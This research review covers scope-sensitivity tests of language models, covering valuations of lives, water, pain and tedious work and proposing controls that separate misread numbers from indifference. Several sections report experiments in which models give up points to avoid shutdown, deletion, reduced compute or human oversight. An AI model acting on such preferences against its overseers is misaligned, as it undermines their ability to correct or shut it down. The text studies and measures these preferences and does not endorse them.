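| People | One level everywhere | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |
| People | At least Level 3 | $217 | $207 | −0.01 |

The small negative slopes are within the margin of error. Most of these rows would fail a test that required a slope of 0.1, as would the people. A flat slope is defensible here, because a family that mostly uses the river near its home gains little from a clean one 300 miles away. Area is a poor measure of what the family gets, so a meaningful slope requires a good whose thousandth unit is as useful as its first.

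Misreading numbers is a poor explanation for the models' failures on area, because the models responded to dollar figures. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the newest models' valuations rose at least in proportion to income, with slopes of 1.0 to 2.2, while the slope in people is usually well below 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o turned down high taxes for a distant watershed but accepted nearly any tax for the family's own. Both sets of questions used the same tax figures, so the models could read the figures but gave them weight only for the distant watershed.

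Alexander and Kling mention a rule of thumb that would explain much of this pattern. An adviser who recommends a fixed share of income, or less when the water is far away, will respond strongly to income but hardly at all to area once the region includes the family's home.

Alexander and Kling also found that how much a model reasons affects the size of its answer. In an earlier round, they asked models directly for the highest acceptable tax. Letting the models reason first made Claude Haiku 4.5's answers 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's 2.3 times as high. If a model answered immediately about 100 units but reasoned first about 10,000, a 2.8-fold increase would add 0.22 to its scope slope.

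### Exchange rates between lives

Asking a model to choose between two outcomes avoids rating scales and prices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) used such choices to estimate how models trade off lives in different countries. Each outcome was a quantity of some good, such as a number of lives saved in Japan. The model saw two outcomes, answered "A" or "B", and then saw them again in the opposite order.

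The researchers assumed that each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, which varies randomly around a mean from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where *μ* is the mean, *σ* is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they are far apart compared with the random variation, it nearly always picks the same one. The researchers found the means that best matched the model's choices, then fitted a curve to the means for each good:

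utility of *N* units = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

"Utility Engineering" calculated exchange rates by finding the quantities at which two goods have the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same estimated utility as one life in Japan.

On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility, so saving ten people instead of one adds as much as saving a million instead of 100,000. Taken literally, the curve means the model assigns far less utility to each additional life as the total grows.

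A model that values every life equally could produce the same curve. Suppose its estimate of each total is wrong by a random factor whose typical size is the same for small and large totals. It will then confuse 10 with 20 as often as 10,000 with 20,000. Taking logarithms turns the random factor into a random amount added to ln(*N*), as in the equations above. So we can't tell from the good fit of a logarithmic curve whether a model values each additional life less or represents the number of lives imprecisely.

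Gambles could help separate these explanations. A model whose value for lives really is logarithmic should be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or 100, whereas a model that values each life equally should prefer the gamble, which saves 50.5 people on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes, which favours the literal reading. But their examples of gambles involve money and elections, so it is still unclear whether the literal reading holds for numbers of lives.

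The curve does not provide a scope slope either, because choices reveal only differences in utility. Suppose the fitted utilities of 100 and 10,000 lives are 1 and 2, which would give a slope of 0.15. Adding 10 to every utility predicts exactly the same choices, but the utilities become 11 and 12 and the slope drops to 0.02, so neither slope measures a property of the model.

Exchange rates are also very sensitive to how steep the utility curves are. If a model's utility for a life in one country is 0.2 higher than for a life in another, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1 when a tenfold increase in lives adds 1 to the utility, but 10 to 1 when it adds only 0.2. A model that responds weakly to numbers will therefore look much more biased between countries. A single rate is fully accurate only when both curves are equally steep, since otherwise the rate changes with the number of lives.

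Finally, the method removes some of the evidence that a scope test is meant to detect. Mazeika and colleagues excluded any good whose utilities did not fit the logarithmic curve closely enough. This could exclude goods whose utilities level off suddenly or jump at a round number. Completely flat utilities would pass, with *a* equal to zero, but would give no meaningful exchange rate.

Even utilities that fit a model's choices well may not affect what it does in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices between outcomes, which included policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. The researchers then asked for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a winning entry would fund an outcome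 the model ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. A direct appeal for effort raised the figure to 76.8 per cent, so the models had room to improve. The lack of effect from the promised funding agrees with the earlier finding that models wrote no better essays to save 1,000 people.

### The same game in different units

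A scope test checks whether the answer changes when the stake grows. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the stakes in the prisoner's dilemma, where theory predicts no change. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2. If both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10.

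Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change which choice is better, just as switching from pounds to pence wouldn't. Han and colleagues used ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of five models played against itself in five languages, ten rounds at a time, for 10,000 games in total.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
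| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Every model's behavior changed by more than chance would explain. Most of the change occurred at multipliers of 1 or less, where many of the penalties are fractions such as 0.02 and 0.6. Grok cooperated far more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less, so averaging the models hid much of the effect.

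Some sensitivity to the multiplier could be reasonable. The prediction of no change assumes that players care only about the penalties, but the prompt also contained a story about a criminal interrogation and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. A fixed preference for cooperation should influence a player most when the penalties are tiny, but Grok cooperated least in that case.

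The instructions about character also had odd effects. At the two smallest multipliers, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Claude and Gemini followed the instructions at larger multipliers, but Qwen and Grok continued to do the opposite. Cooperation rates are therefore a doubtful measure of how much these models care about the other player.

How models represent fractions may be part of the explanation, since penalties below one are rare in training text and tokenizers split them differently from whole numbers. A small check on Gemini provides evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about one percentage point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 in the same notation changed it by almost ten points. Han and colleagues list differences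 in post-training and associations learned from human text as other possible causes, but their design cannot separate the effects of these causes.

The game is a reason for caution about positive results in scope tests. A model's answers can change with the numbers in the prompt even when the value at stake stays the same, so a rising slope could also come from how the stakes are written. Fractions below one seem the riskiest, and a tester can usually avoid them by using a smaller unit, such as 30 minutes of work instead of 0.5 hours.

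### Counts, totals and percentages

In the game experiment in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) changed the numbers and kept the situation the same. A model could keep a credit or give it to a partner, who would receive three. The prompt gave the number of participants in the study (40, 200 or 1,000), which models might or might not treat as relevant, and the number of participants who had complained that this partner kept credits (1, 5 or 25).

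The researchers gave the complaints as a count, either alone or with a percentage, as in "25 of the 40 participants (62.5%)". The table shows how often two of the models gave the credit after 25 complaints. Each figure is based on about 24 decisions.

| Model and wording | 40 participants | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, count | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, percentage | 0% | 96% | 100% |
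| DeepSeek V4 Flash, count | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, percentage | 4% | 33% | 54% |

Wu and Xiao detected no effect of the number of participants in any of the four models they tested with counts alone. With percentages, both models in the table gave more often as the complaints became a smaller share of the group. Claude switched abruptly from never giving to nearly always giving, while DeepSeek changed gradually.

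Any of these models can work out that 25 is 62.5 per cent of 40, and DeepSeek was running in its reasoning mode. The prompt gave both numbers, but the models' decisions followed the percentage only when the prompt stated it. Ignoring the total is not necessarily a mistake, because 25 complaints about one person are worrying in a group of any size. But a tester can get a flat slope by leaving out the percentage, or a steep one from the same facts by including it.

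The count wording was also milder, saying that the partner "sometimes" kept credits, and the percentage wording repeated the total right next to the count. Wu and Xiao therefore compare group sizes only within each wording. The percentage may not explain all of the change, since putting "of the 40 participants" beside the number of complaints could have helped too.

Wu and Xiao also found that the models' general willingness to give was unstable. When a model had no information about its partner, the share of decisions to give rose from roughly 60 per cent to 93 per cent within days, although the model's name had not changed. A tester who asked about 100 jobs on Monday and 1,000,000 on Friday could mistake such a shift for a response to the larger number. Alexander and Kling faced this risk in the water study, where some of the votes on the local watershed and the region were a week apart,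 but their comparisons from a single day gave the same verdicts.

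## Experiments that vary stakes for the AI system itself

Researchers who want to know what a model prefers for itself use stakes such as pain, shutdown or tedious work, because money, lives and clean water matter mainly to people. Keeling and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2024 with a game that later studies have copied.

### A points game with a price in pain

The model must pick 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Its instructions are to get as many points as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brings a moment of pain, which the prompt grades either by number, from 1 to 10, or in eight verbal steps from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A model that gives more weight to avoiding the pain than to gaining one more point should pick 2.

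Keeling and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times on nine models. When the prompt mentioned no pain or pleasure, all nine picked 3 every time. The table shows what six of them did when the prompt mentioned pain.

| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switches to avoiding pain at 3 | Switches at "moderate" |
| GPT-4o | Switches at 3 | Mostly avoids pain at every grade |
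| Command R+ | Switches at 6 | Switches at "very intense", returns to points at "excruciating" |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly takes the points, less often from 8 upwards | Always takes the points |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoids pain at every level | Always avoids pain |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Always avoids pain | Always avoids pain |

A model's result can depend on whether the pain scale uses numbers or words. On the numerical scale, GPT-4o took the three points in at least 96 per cent of runs at levels 1 and 2, but almost never at level 5 or above. When the scale used words, it avoided even "extremely mild" pain 90 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 405B responded a little to the numerical scale and not at all to the verbal one.

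The numbers only go up to 10, so misread numerals cannot explain much here. A bigger problem is that avoiding pain in the game never requires giving up more than one point. Suppose one model would give up 2 points to avoid pain of any level, while another would give up 2 points at level 1, 4 at level 2 and 20 at level 10. The first has a scope slope of 0 and the second a slope of 1, but both would pick option 2 every time. Gemini 1.5 Pro could be like either of these models, or its safety training may have taught it to avoid pain at any level, as Keeling and colleagues suggest. Even a clear switch between options shows only the level at which a model will give up one point to avoid pain.

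Command R+ is a better candidate for a false negative, but the cause would be how it read a word. It took the points 98 per cent of the time for both "mild" and "excruciating" pain, so a tester who used only those two grades would have found no difference. But it took the points only 10 per cent of the time for "very intense" pain. Keeling and colleagues think it missed the intended meaning of some grades. It also avoided "extremely mild" pain in 10 per cent of runs and "mild" pain in none, perhaps because it reacted to the word "extremely".

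In another version of the game, picking 2 brought pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave up a point for the pleasure, however intense it was. Because the models were told to maximise points, this may show only that they followed instructions.

A model can also behave the same way at every level of pain while its internal states differ. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave the game to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. The model nearly always avoided the pain, whether they graded it in numbers or words. Their probes of its internal states accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in the stated pain numbers. But they fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, which contained only ten different numbers, so this result is weak evidence that the model encodes intensity.

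Bianco and Shiller also pushed the model's internal states along the direction that separates pain prompts from pleasure prompts. Only very large pushes changed how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3. They did not try a direction from mild to severe pain, which would have tested whether the model uses the intensity of the pain.

### Shutdown, deletion and free time

*Beyond Mimicry* kept the game but replaced pain with things that could happen to an AI system. In five versions, picking 3 led to shutdown, a chance of deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities or a period of human oversight. In a sixth, picking 2 led to free time. The study ranked each stake from 0 to 10 and ran every rank 50 times on eight models, which gave 48 combinations of model and stake.

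No trade-off was detected in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and stake. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo account for twelve of these, because neither showed a trade-off for any stake. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.1 account for five each, GPT-5 for three and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for one.

The study contains evidence that some of these models did not misread the numerals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points when the deletion rank was 4 or lower and avoided deletion from 5 upwards, so it could read and use the ranks, and its flat answers about free time must have another cause. GPT-5 also responded to the deletion rank but not to free time or oversight. The study has no such comparison for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though it is hard to believe that the model confused 1 with 10.

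The study's better-known result, that only five of the 48 combinations showed coherent preferences, is probably an undercount. A combination qualified only if the model's choices never reversed direction between neighbouring ranks, and with 50 answers per rank, chance alone will often cause a small reversal. GPT-4o's choices about restricted capabilities changed by 90 percentage points across the ranks, yet the researchers classed them as a weak trade-off. The count of 26 does not depend on this rule.

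A model might also avoid shutdown only because it expects to lose points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers added a sentence saying this was the final round. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was then no longer statistically significant, which they took as partial support for the idea. But the fitted coefficient moved only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the new test had 10 answers per rank instead of 50, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed.

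### What rank 0 can rule out

A model that reacts only to the word "deletion" would avoid option 3 even at rank 0, where there is no threat. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points at rank 0 and avoided deletion at every rank from 1 to 10.

The control does not show that a model treats a larger rank as a larger stake. Opus 4.1 responded in the same way to a 10 per cent chance of deletion and to certain deletion. The researchers still counted this as a trade-off with a switching point of 0.50, because they included rank 0 in the analysis. Without rank 0, the result would not vary with rank. Their effect size compares ranks 0 to 5 with ranks 6 to 10, and the reported value of 0.577 is exactly what their formula gives when only one of the first six ranks differs from all the others.

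That flat result could still hide a steep slope, because the game never charges more than one point.

Rank 0 is even less informative about a model that takes the points at every rank, as the Claude models often did. Such a model may not mind the threat, may not believe it, or may prioritise the instruction to maximise points.

### Ranks and quantities

A rank of 7 is easy to read, but in most of these prompts it does not stand for any definite amount.

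| Stake | What rank 10 means in the prompt | Definite amount? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A 100 per cent chance | Yes |
| Shutdown | The longest shutdown imaginable | No |
| Human oversight | The longest oversight imaginable | No |
| Less computing power | The worst reduction imaginable | No |
| Restricted capabilities | The longest shutdown imaginable | No |
| Free time | The longest block of time | No |

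The entry for restricted capabilities seems to have been copied from the shutdown prompt by mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to this prompt was the study's only smooth, large trade-off.

Suppose a model takes the longest imaginable shutdown to be 100 years. If it assumes the ranks are evenly spaced, rank 1 means 10 years and rank 7 means 70. But it could instead assume that rank 1 means one second and that each rank multiplies the length by the same factor, about 11. Rank 7 would then mean about 25 days.

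The scope slope depends on which reading the model adopts. If the model rates a shutdown of rank 7 as twice as bad as one of rank 1, the slope is 0.36 on the first reading, where the length rises by a factor of 7, and 0.05 on the second, where it rises by a factor of about two million. The same answers would therefore pass a test that requires a slope of 0.1 on the first reading and fail it on the second.

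A model could therefore read every numeral correctly and still fail because it takes all the ranks to mean similar lengths of time. Asking it whether 7 is more than 3 would not reveal the problem. Pain ranks are less vague, because Keeling and colleagues adapted theirs from a scale that hospitals use and models have presumably read about patients who rate their pain at 7, whereas there is no similar custom for rating shutdowns.

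### A real number of jobs

In their study of tedious work, Wang and colleagues varied the number of jobs instead of a rank. Each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 5 or 10 words alphabetically, and then did the version it chose. The longer version always had twice as many items. For most tasks, the pairs ran from 5 and 10 up to 80 and 160, with 30 trials for each pair.

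A model might prefer to write less whatever the task, so the researchers compared three tedious tasks with three creative ones, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. They measured how much more often a model chose the shorter version when the work was tedious. This gap was wider in more capable models. It correlated with a general index of capability at 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance (p = 0.10).

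A numeracy failure is very unlikely in this design because the model sees both quantities together and the prompt also lists the items. A model that misread "160" would still see the longer list.

Choosing the shorter task shows that the amount of tedious work matters to a model, but not how quickly its aversion grows with that amount. The design could provide some evidence on this, because the difference between the two versions grows from 5 items to 80. If a model minds every item equally, its preference for the shorter version should become stronger as the tasks get longer. If its aversion follows the logarithm of the number of items, doubling the work always adds the same amount of aversion, so the preference should stay level. Wang and colleagues fitted curves that could show this difference, but their main measure averages over each curve.

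The largest task had 160 items. A tester can't easily make a model do a million jobs, so tests of very large stakes will probably have to keep using hypothetical scenarios.

For small quantities, a tester could leave out numerals so that the model has no number to misread. Williams describes a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues that put transcripts of conversations into a model's prompt, as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The study compared different kinds of conversation, but the same method could compare one distressing conversation with ten.

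### The same outcomes in five formats

In August 2026, Hung presented eight models with the same 15 outcomes, five times in each of five formats, to see whether the formats measure the same thing. One format used the numbered ranks from *Beyond Mimicry*, and another used verbal grades from Keeling and colleagues. The other three asked the model to choose between two outcomes, predict its own choice, or state an exchange rate between outcomes.

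Switching from numbers to words made little difference to which outcomes the models seemed to prefer. Averaged over all the models, the correlation between the two points games was 0.86. But direct choices had almost no correlation with the numbered game (0.01) and a weak negative one with the verbal game (−0.29). The negative figure may be partly an error, because Hung had to reword the favourable outcomes for the verbal game.

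If models often misread the ranks, results from the numbered and verbal games should have differed more. But an average over eight models could hide a difference in one of them, like the one Keeling and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Also, neither game gave definite amounts, so the similar results do not show that the models understood the ranks as intended.

Hung's figure for how much of the difference between models depends on the format comes from two variances. The part of a model's ranking of outcomes that stayed the same in every format had a variance of 0.0279, and the part that changed with the format had a variance of 0.1963:

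0.1963 ÷ (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6 per cent.

Some of this could arise by chance. Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format had no effect. Across them, the share averaged 27.8 per cent, and the highest was 44.2 per cent.

Words such as "mild" and "intense" do not describe four of the outcomes well, because those outcomes varied in probability, delay, duration or number. Leaving out these four outcomes lowered the share to 77.7 per cent, so the mismatch explains only a small part of the disagreement. Hung reduced each points game to a single switching point, so the published results do not show how the models' answers changed as those quantities grew.

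Adding formats would make the model's ranking of the outcomes much more reliable than repeating the questions would. Hung estimates how well the ranking would hold up with new formats and new answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study as run scored 0.35. Doubling the number of formats would raise this to 0.52, while doubling the number of repeats would raise it to only 0.38. A score of 0.80 would require about 38 formats.

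Models' attitudes to human oversight scored 0.89, but weight deletion and memory between conversations scored 0. The models differed on deletion within each format, but those differences were not consistent across formats. All the models could still dislike deletion, because a shared aversion would not show up as a difference between them.

These estimates leave out three of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8. When asked for an exchange rate, Claude answered exactly zero on every item that Hung could score. Those answers alone would suggest that it had no preference among the 15 outcomes. But when Hung averaged Claude's scores over all the formats, Claude ranked some outcomes above others, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with Gemini's.

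## Controls that separate failing to value from failing to represent

Suppose again that a model offers 20 points to spare other copies of itself 100 alphabetising jobs, and also 20 points to spare them 1,000,000. The model may be indifferent to the extra jobs, or it may have misread the number. To find out which, the tester needs a control, which is a second measurement for which the two explanations predict different results.

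Some controls make answers rise with the number regardless of what the model values. This produces a false positive, in which a model passes the scope test without valuing the larger stake more. Researchers have tried some of the eight controls below, often for other purposes, and the rest are still proposals.

### Asking about the numeral in a separate conversation

The easiest control to run is a numeracy check. The tester keeps the scenario and the numeral word for word, but replaces the request for an offer with a question that has a right answer, such as whether the copies face more or fewer than 10,000 jobs. If the scope test required the model to reply at once, the check should too.

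The check should be in a separate conversation from the offer, because the model could otherwise compare the million with the check's figure of 10,000 if the check came first, or see the offer it had already made if the check came second.

The check fails a model that misreads the numeral but not one that is indifferent. A few questions are enough, because only very frequent misreading can flatten the scope slope. Suppose a model values every job equally but reads 1,000,000 as 100 in some of its conversations. If the tester averages the logarithms of its offers, the slope is 1 minus the share of conversations with a misreading. The slope would fall below 0.1 only if the model misread the number more than nine times in ten, and ten questions would almost certainly expose that. Some of the questions should have "fewer" as the right answer, since small models sometimes favour one answer whatever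 the numbers are.

The check should keep the full scenario. Yuchi and colleagues had small models compare numbers without units or a setting, and they list this as a limitation of their study.

Passing the control does not show that the model used the magnitude when it made the offer. *ManagerBench* (2025) has the same problem with harm instead of numbers. It compares how well models perceive harm with how well they avoid it, finds that operational goals easily override the perception, and concludes that the fault is "flawed prioritization". That conclusion needs evidence that the models used their perception of harm when deciding. The models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more severe, which is some evidence that they did.

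### A factual question that has to scale

A stricter check is to pose a question whose answer must grow in proportion to the number. The tester could say that each job produces a 3-megabyte log file and ask how much storage the files need. The right answers are 300 megabytes for 100 jobs and 3,000,000 megabytes for a million, a slope of 1 on log-log axes. A model that treated a million as about 158 would answer only about 474 megabytes.

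No published scope test of an AI system seems to have included such a task, so this is a proposal. It would measure how much of the flatness comes from representation. A factual answer uses the first and last steps of the chain from numeral to answer but skips the value step, so its slope is *p* × *r*. Dividing the scope slope by this factual slope gives *q*, the slope of the value step. A model with a slope of 0.37 at every step would have a scope slope of 0.051 and a factual slope of 0.137, and 0.051 ÷ 0.137 is 0.37. The division assumes that the model represents the number equally well in both tasks and writes megabytes as accurately as it writes points, but neither assumption is certain.

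A model could also answer the storage question correctly by manipulating digits, since it only has to copy 1,000,000 and change the 1 to a 3. A question answered in words is harder to pass that way. For instance, the tester could ask whether all the files would fit on one DVD, which holds 4.7 gigabytes. The files from 100 jobs would fit easily, but the files from a million jobs would need more than 600 discs.

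### Digits, commas, words and powers of ten

The tester can also repeat the scope test with the larger stake written as 1000000, 1,000,000, "one million" and 1 × 10⁶, and the smaller stake in matching notation. With 50 repeats of each prompt, this takes 350 conversations, compared with 100 for a single notation. The smaller stake needs only three versions because 100 is written the same way in the first two notations.

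Misreadings caused by tokenization should vary with the notation, as GPT-3.5's addition errors did when Singh and Strouse added commas, while indifference should stay the same. A slope of 0.05 without commas and 0.8 with them would be strong evidence of a false negative. If the slope is 0.05 in all four notations, a misreading specific to one notation cannot be the cause.

However, the four results are not independent. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched 17 models for individual units that respond most strongly to numbers of a certain size. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, these units' responses to digits and to number words had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen units. Levy and Geva likewise report evidence that their digit probes, trained only on numerals, extend to number words. The notations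 therefore seem to share part of their representation, and an error in the shared part would flatten all four slopes.

Notation can also change the meaning. "A million jobs" may be an exaggeration, and 10⁶ looks like part of a physics exercise, which might prompt a model to calculate. If a slope rises only in scientific notation, the result is therefore hard to interpret.

### Smaller numbers and familiar units

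One control restates a large number in units that are easier to grasp. At one minute each, 100 jobs take an hour and 40 minutes, and a million take nearly two years of non-stop work. A model that values the jobs but cannot represent a million of them might still be able to represent two years. The best evidence for this control comes from people. Their judgments of wars became almost proportional to the losses when researchers gave deaths per day instead of total deaths. Using the control on a model's own stakes is only a proposal.

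Two stakes that differ by a factor of 10,000 cannot both be small whole numbers in the same unit, so the tester has to change the unit or shrink the gap. Changing the unit is risky because small models compare quantities partly by treating the numeral and the unit separately, and between "100 minutes" and "2 years" the numeral falls while the unit grows. "Two years" is also associated with prison sentences and human lifetimes, and a higher offer might be a response to those associations.

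Shrinking the gap avoids both problems. The tester could compare 2 jobs with 20, or list the jobs so that the prompt contains no numerals. Nested stakes, like the clean-water policies that Alexander and Kling compared, also avoid large numbers. An AI version might offer to spare the copies either alphabetising alone or both alphabetising and data entry.

If the answers are flat even with stakes this small, misreading can't be the reason. If they are steep, misreading is only one possible explanation for flat answers at larger numbers. A model that cares about every job but misreads large numerals would have a steep slope from 2 to 20 and a flat one from 100 to 1,000,000, but so would a model that reads every numeral correctly and stops caring after the first few dozen jobs.

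### Something to compare the number with

A model may read the number one million correctly and still fail to represent whether a million alphabetising jobs is a lot of work. The mildest remedy is to state the same reference quantity in every conversation. For example, the prompt could say that a copy normally does about 500 such jobs a week, which makes a hundred jobs one day's work in a five-day week and a million jobs more than 38 years' work. The tester can go further and show the model its own earlier offers, or ask about all the quantities in one prompt.

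If the model lacked a comparison, each of these steps should raise the slope. The last two did so when Marks and Vollberg asked two models about money. Those two steps also lengthen the prompt, but Marks and Vollberg see no obvious reason why length alone would make the ratings more linear.

An indifferent model's answers should stay flat, but number matching can make them rise with the amounts in the list. The crudest form, repeating the stated amount, can occur even without a list. Marks and Vollberg's base model, Llama 3.1 405B, did this in 191 of 4,626 ratings, although each prompt contained only one amount. Deleting exact repeats does not remove answers that a model produces by scaling the numbers down.

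Two further checks, both proposals, would catch it:

- **A number that means nothing.** The tester asks what the model would give to spare a copy one job, and labels it job number 100 or job number 1,000,000. If offers rise with the label, the steep slope in the original list is not evidence of caring.
- **A number that runs backwards.** The tester says how many of 1,000,000 jobs would remain. Leaving 100 spares 999,900 jobs, and leaving 999,900 spares only 100. A model that values the jobs should offer less as the stated number rises, and a number matcher should offer more.

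Reference quantities can also affect the answer. A million jobs look enormous next to 500 a week and trivial next to ten billion a year, so the tester should try several references and compare the slopes of the offers rather than their sizes.

### Time to reason, or a calculator

If misreading caused the flat slope, letting the model reason before it answers should raise the slope. An indifferent model could write that a million jobs take about 16,667 hours and still offer 20 points. The tester would then know that the model had the correct size available when it made the offer.

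But reasoning can give a model a moral rule as well as a sense of the size. A model might reason that each job counts equally and multiply its offer by 10,000, or recognise a standard scope test and give the expected answer. Reasoning more than doubled some of the valuations in Alexander and Kling's water study, although nobody suspects that the models had misread the tax.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. In later tests, these rates were much closer to one for one when the models reasoned before answering. The models may have reasoned that all lives are equal. But a stronger response to the number of lives would have the same effect, even if the models' preference between countries stayed the same, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

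An experimenter can supply the size without the rule by doing the arithmetic with a calculator, putting the result in the prompt, and making the model answer immediately. This three-way comparison is a proposal.

| Immediate answer | Arithmetic supplied, immediate answer | Free reasoning | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Steep | Steep | The model had not represented the size |
| Flat | Flat | Steep | Reasoning supplied a rule, or the model recognised the test |
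| Flat | Flat | Flat | Indifference, a refusal or a full answer scale |

Supplying the arithmetic also gives the model a hint that the number matters, so the first row is not proof. People will disagree about the second row too. Someone who thinks a model's considered answer is the best guide to its values would count the steep slope as the true one and the immediate answer as the mistake, but even then the mistake would not be a misread numeral.

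### A reference good with identical numerals

The most informative control that needs only the model's answers changes only the good. A tester who suspects that a model is indifferent to its own shutdown would ask what it would give up to prevent the shutdown of 100 copies of itself, and then of 1,000,000 copies. The tester would then ask the same questions about human deaths. Each question is asked in a separate conversation, with the same numerals, notation, sentence structure and answer format.

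| | Shutdown answers flat | Shutdown answers scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Human lives flat** | No conclusion: the numerals, the format or the values could be responsible | The numerals work, and lives were a poor choice of reference good |
| **Human lives scale** | The numerals are not the problem | The model passes the scope test |

The bottom-left result is strong because the answers about lives show that the model used the magnitude, whereas a numeracy check shows only that the model can report it. To scale its answers about lives, the model had to read the numeral, let the size affect a valuation, and express the result on the tester's scale, all without a second quantity for comparison. A failure to understand the same numeral therefore probably doesn't explain the model's flat answers about shutdown.

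If reading and answering work equally well for both goods, *p* and *r* are the same in both slopes and cancel when the tester divides one slope by the other. If the slope is 0.8 for lives and 0.05 for shutdowns, the value step for shutdowns is one sixteenth as steep as the one for lives. If the model also values lives at most in proportion to their number, the shutdown slope would be no more than about 0.06 even with perfect reading and answering. With a slope of only 0.3 for lives, the same calculation allows a shutdown slope of up to 0.17, which would pass a test that required 0.1. A measured slope of 0.05 therefore shows a real failure by that standard only if the reference good has a slope of at least 0.5.

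*Beyond Mimicry* comes closest to an existing example because it used the same 0-to-10 ranks and the same template for five threats. The table shows the largest difference between any two ranks in GPT-5's choices.

| Threat to GPT-5 | Largest change across ranks |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 88 percentage points |
| Shutdown | 36 points |
| Restricted capabilities | 22 points |
| Less computing power | 6 points |
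| Human oversight | 2 points |

GPT-5's response to deletion rules out misread numerals as the cause of its flat answers about oversight. This does not show that GPT-5 is indifferent to oversight, because only the deletion ranks stood for definite amounts. A proper reference good must share the unit as well as the numerals, so the example proposed above counts individual deaths and shutdowns.

Human lives are a promising reference good, since Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities for lives rise with the number saved. But a model that picks 1,000 lives over 10 in a direct choice may still give both the same rating when asked about each separately. The tester should therefore first measure how much the model's ratings change with the number of lives in the format the test will use, which doubles the number of conversations.

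The starting ratings have to match too. If the model rates 100 shutdowns at 95 out of 100 and 100 deaths at 20, the rating for deaths can rise much further than the rating for shutdowns. The tester can make the worse-rated outcome milder until both start at about the same rating.

Training text contains many arguments that every life counts equally but few about shutting down AI systems, so a model might scale its answers about lives by reciting the rule that each life counts equally. The control would still test whether the model reads numbers correctly, because it has to do so to apply the rule. But the slope for lives doesn't prove that the model cares about lives. A more closely matched comparison, also only proposed, would pair a million alphabetising jobs for copies of the model with a million for human clerks, so that only who has to do the work differs.

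### Reading and editing the internal magnitude

Researchers who can record a model's internal states can run the scope prompt with a few hundred different quantities and train a probe to recover the quantity from those states. A probe at the numeral will probably succeed. In each of the 17 models that Wu and colleagues examined, the best single unit had a correlation of 0.68 or more with the size of numbers not used to select it.

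A probe at the last token before the answer is more relevant, because information about the size has to reach that point to affect the offer. If the probe finds an accurate size there, the model did not lose the number earlier. If it finds nothing, the result is ambiguous, because a model indifferent to size would not need the number at that point.

The next step is to copy the model's internal state for 1,000,000 into the prompt about 100 jobs and see whether the offer changes. The state should come from a prompt in which the model demonstrably used the million, such as the one about human lives. A state taken from the prompt about 1,000,000 jobs couldn't separate the two explanations, because the model offers 20 points for both job counts and even a perfect swap would leave the offer at 20. If inserting the state from the lives prompt raises the offer, the original jobs prompt had left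 the model without a usable magnitude. If the offer stays at 20, and the same edit does change answers about lives, indifference is the likelier cause. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

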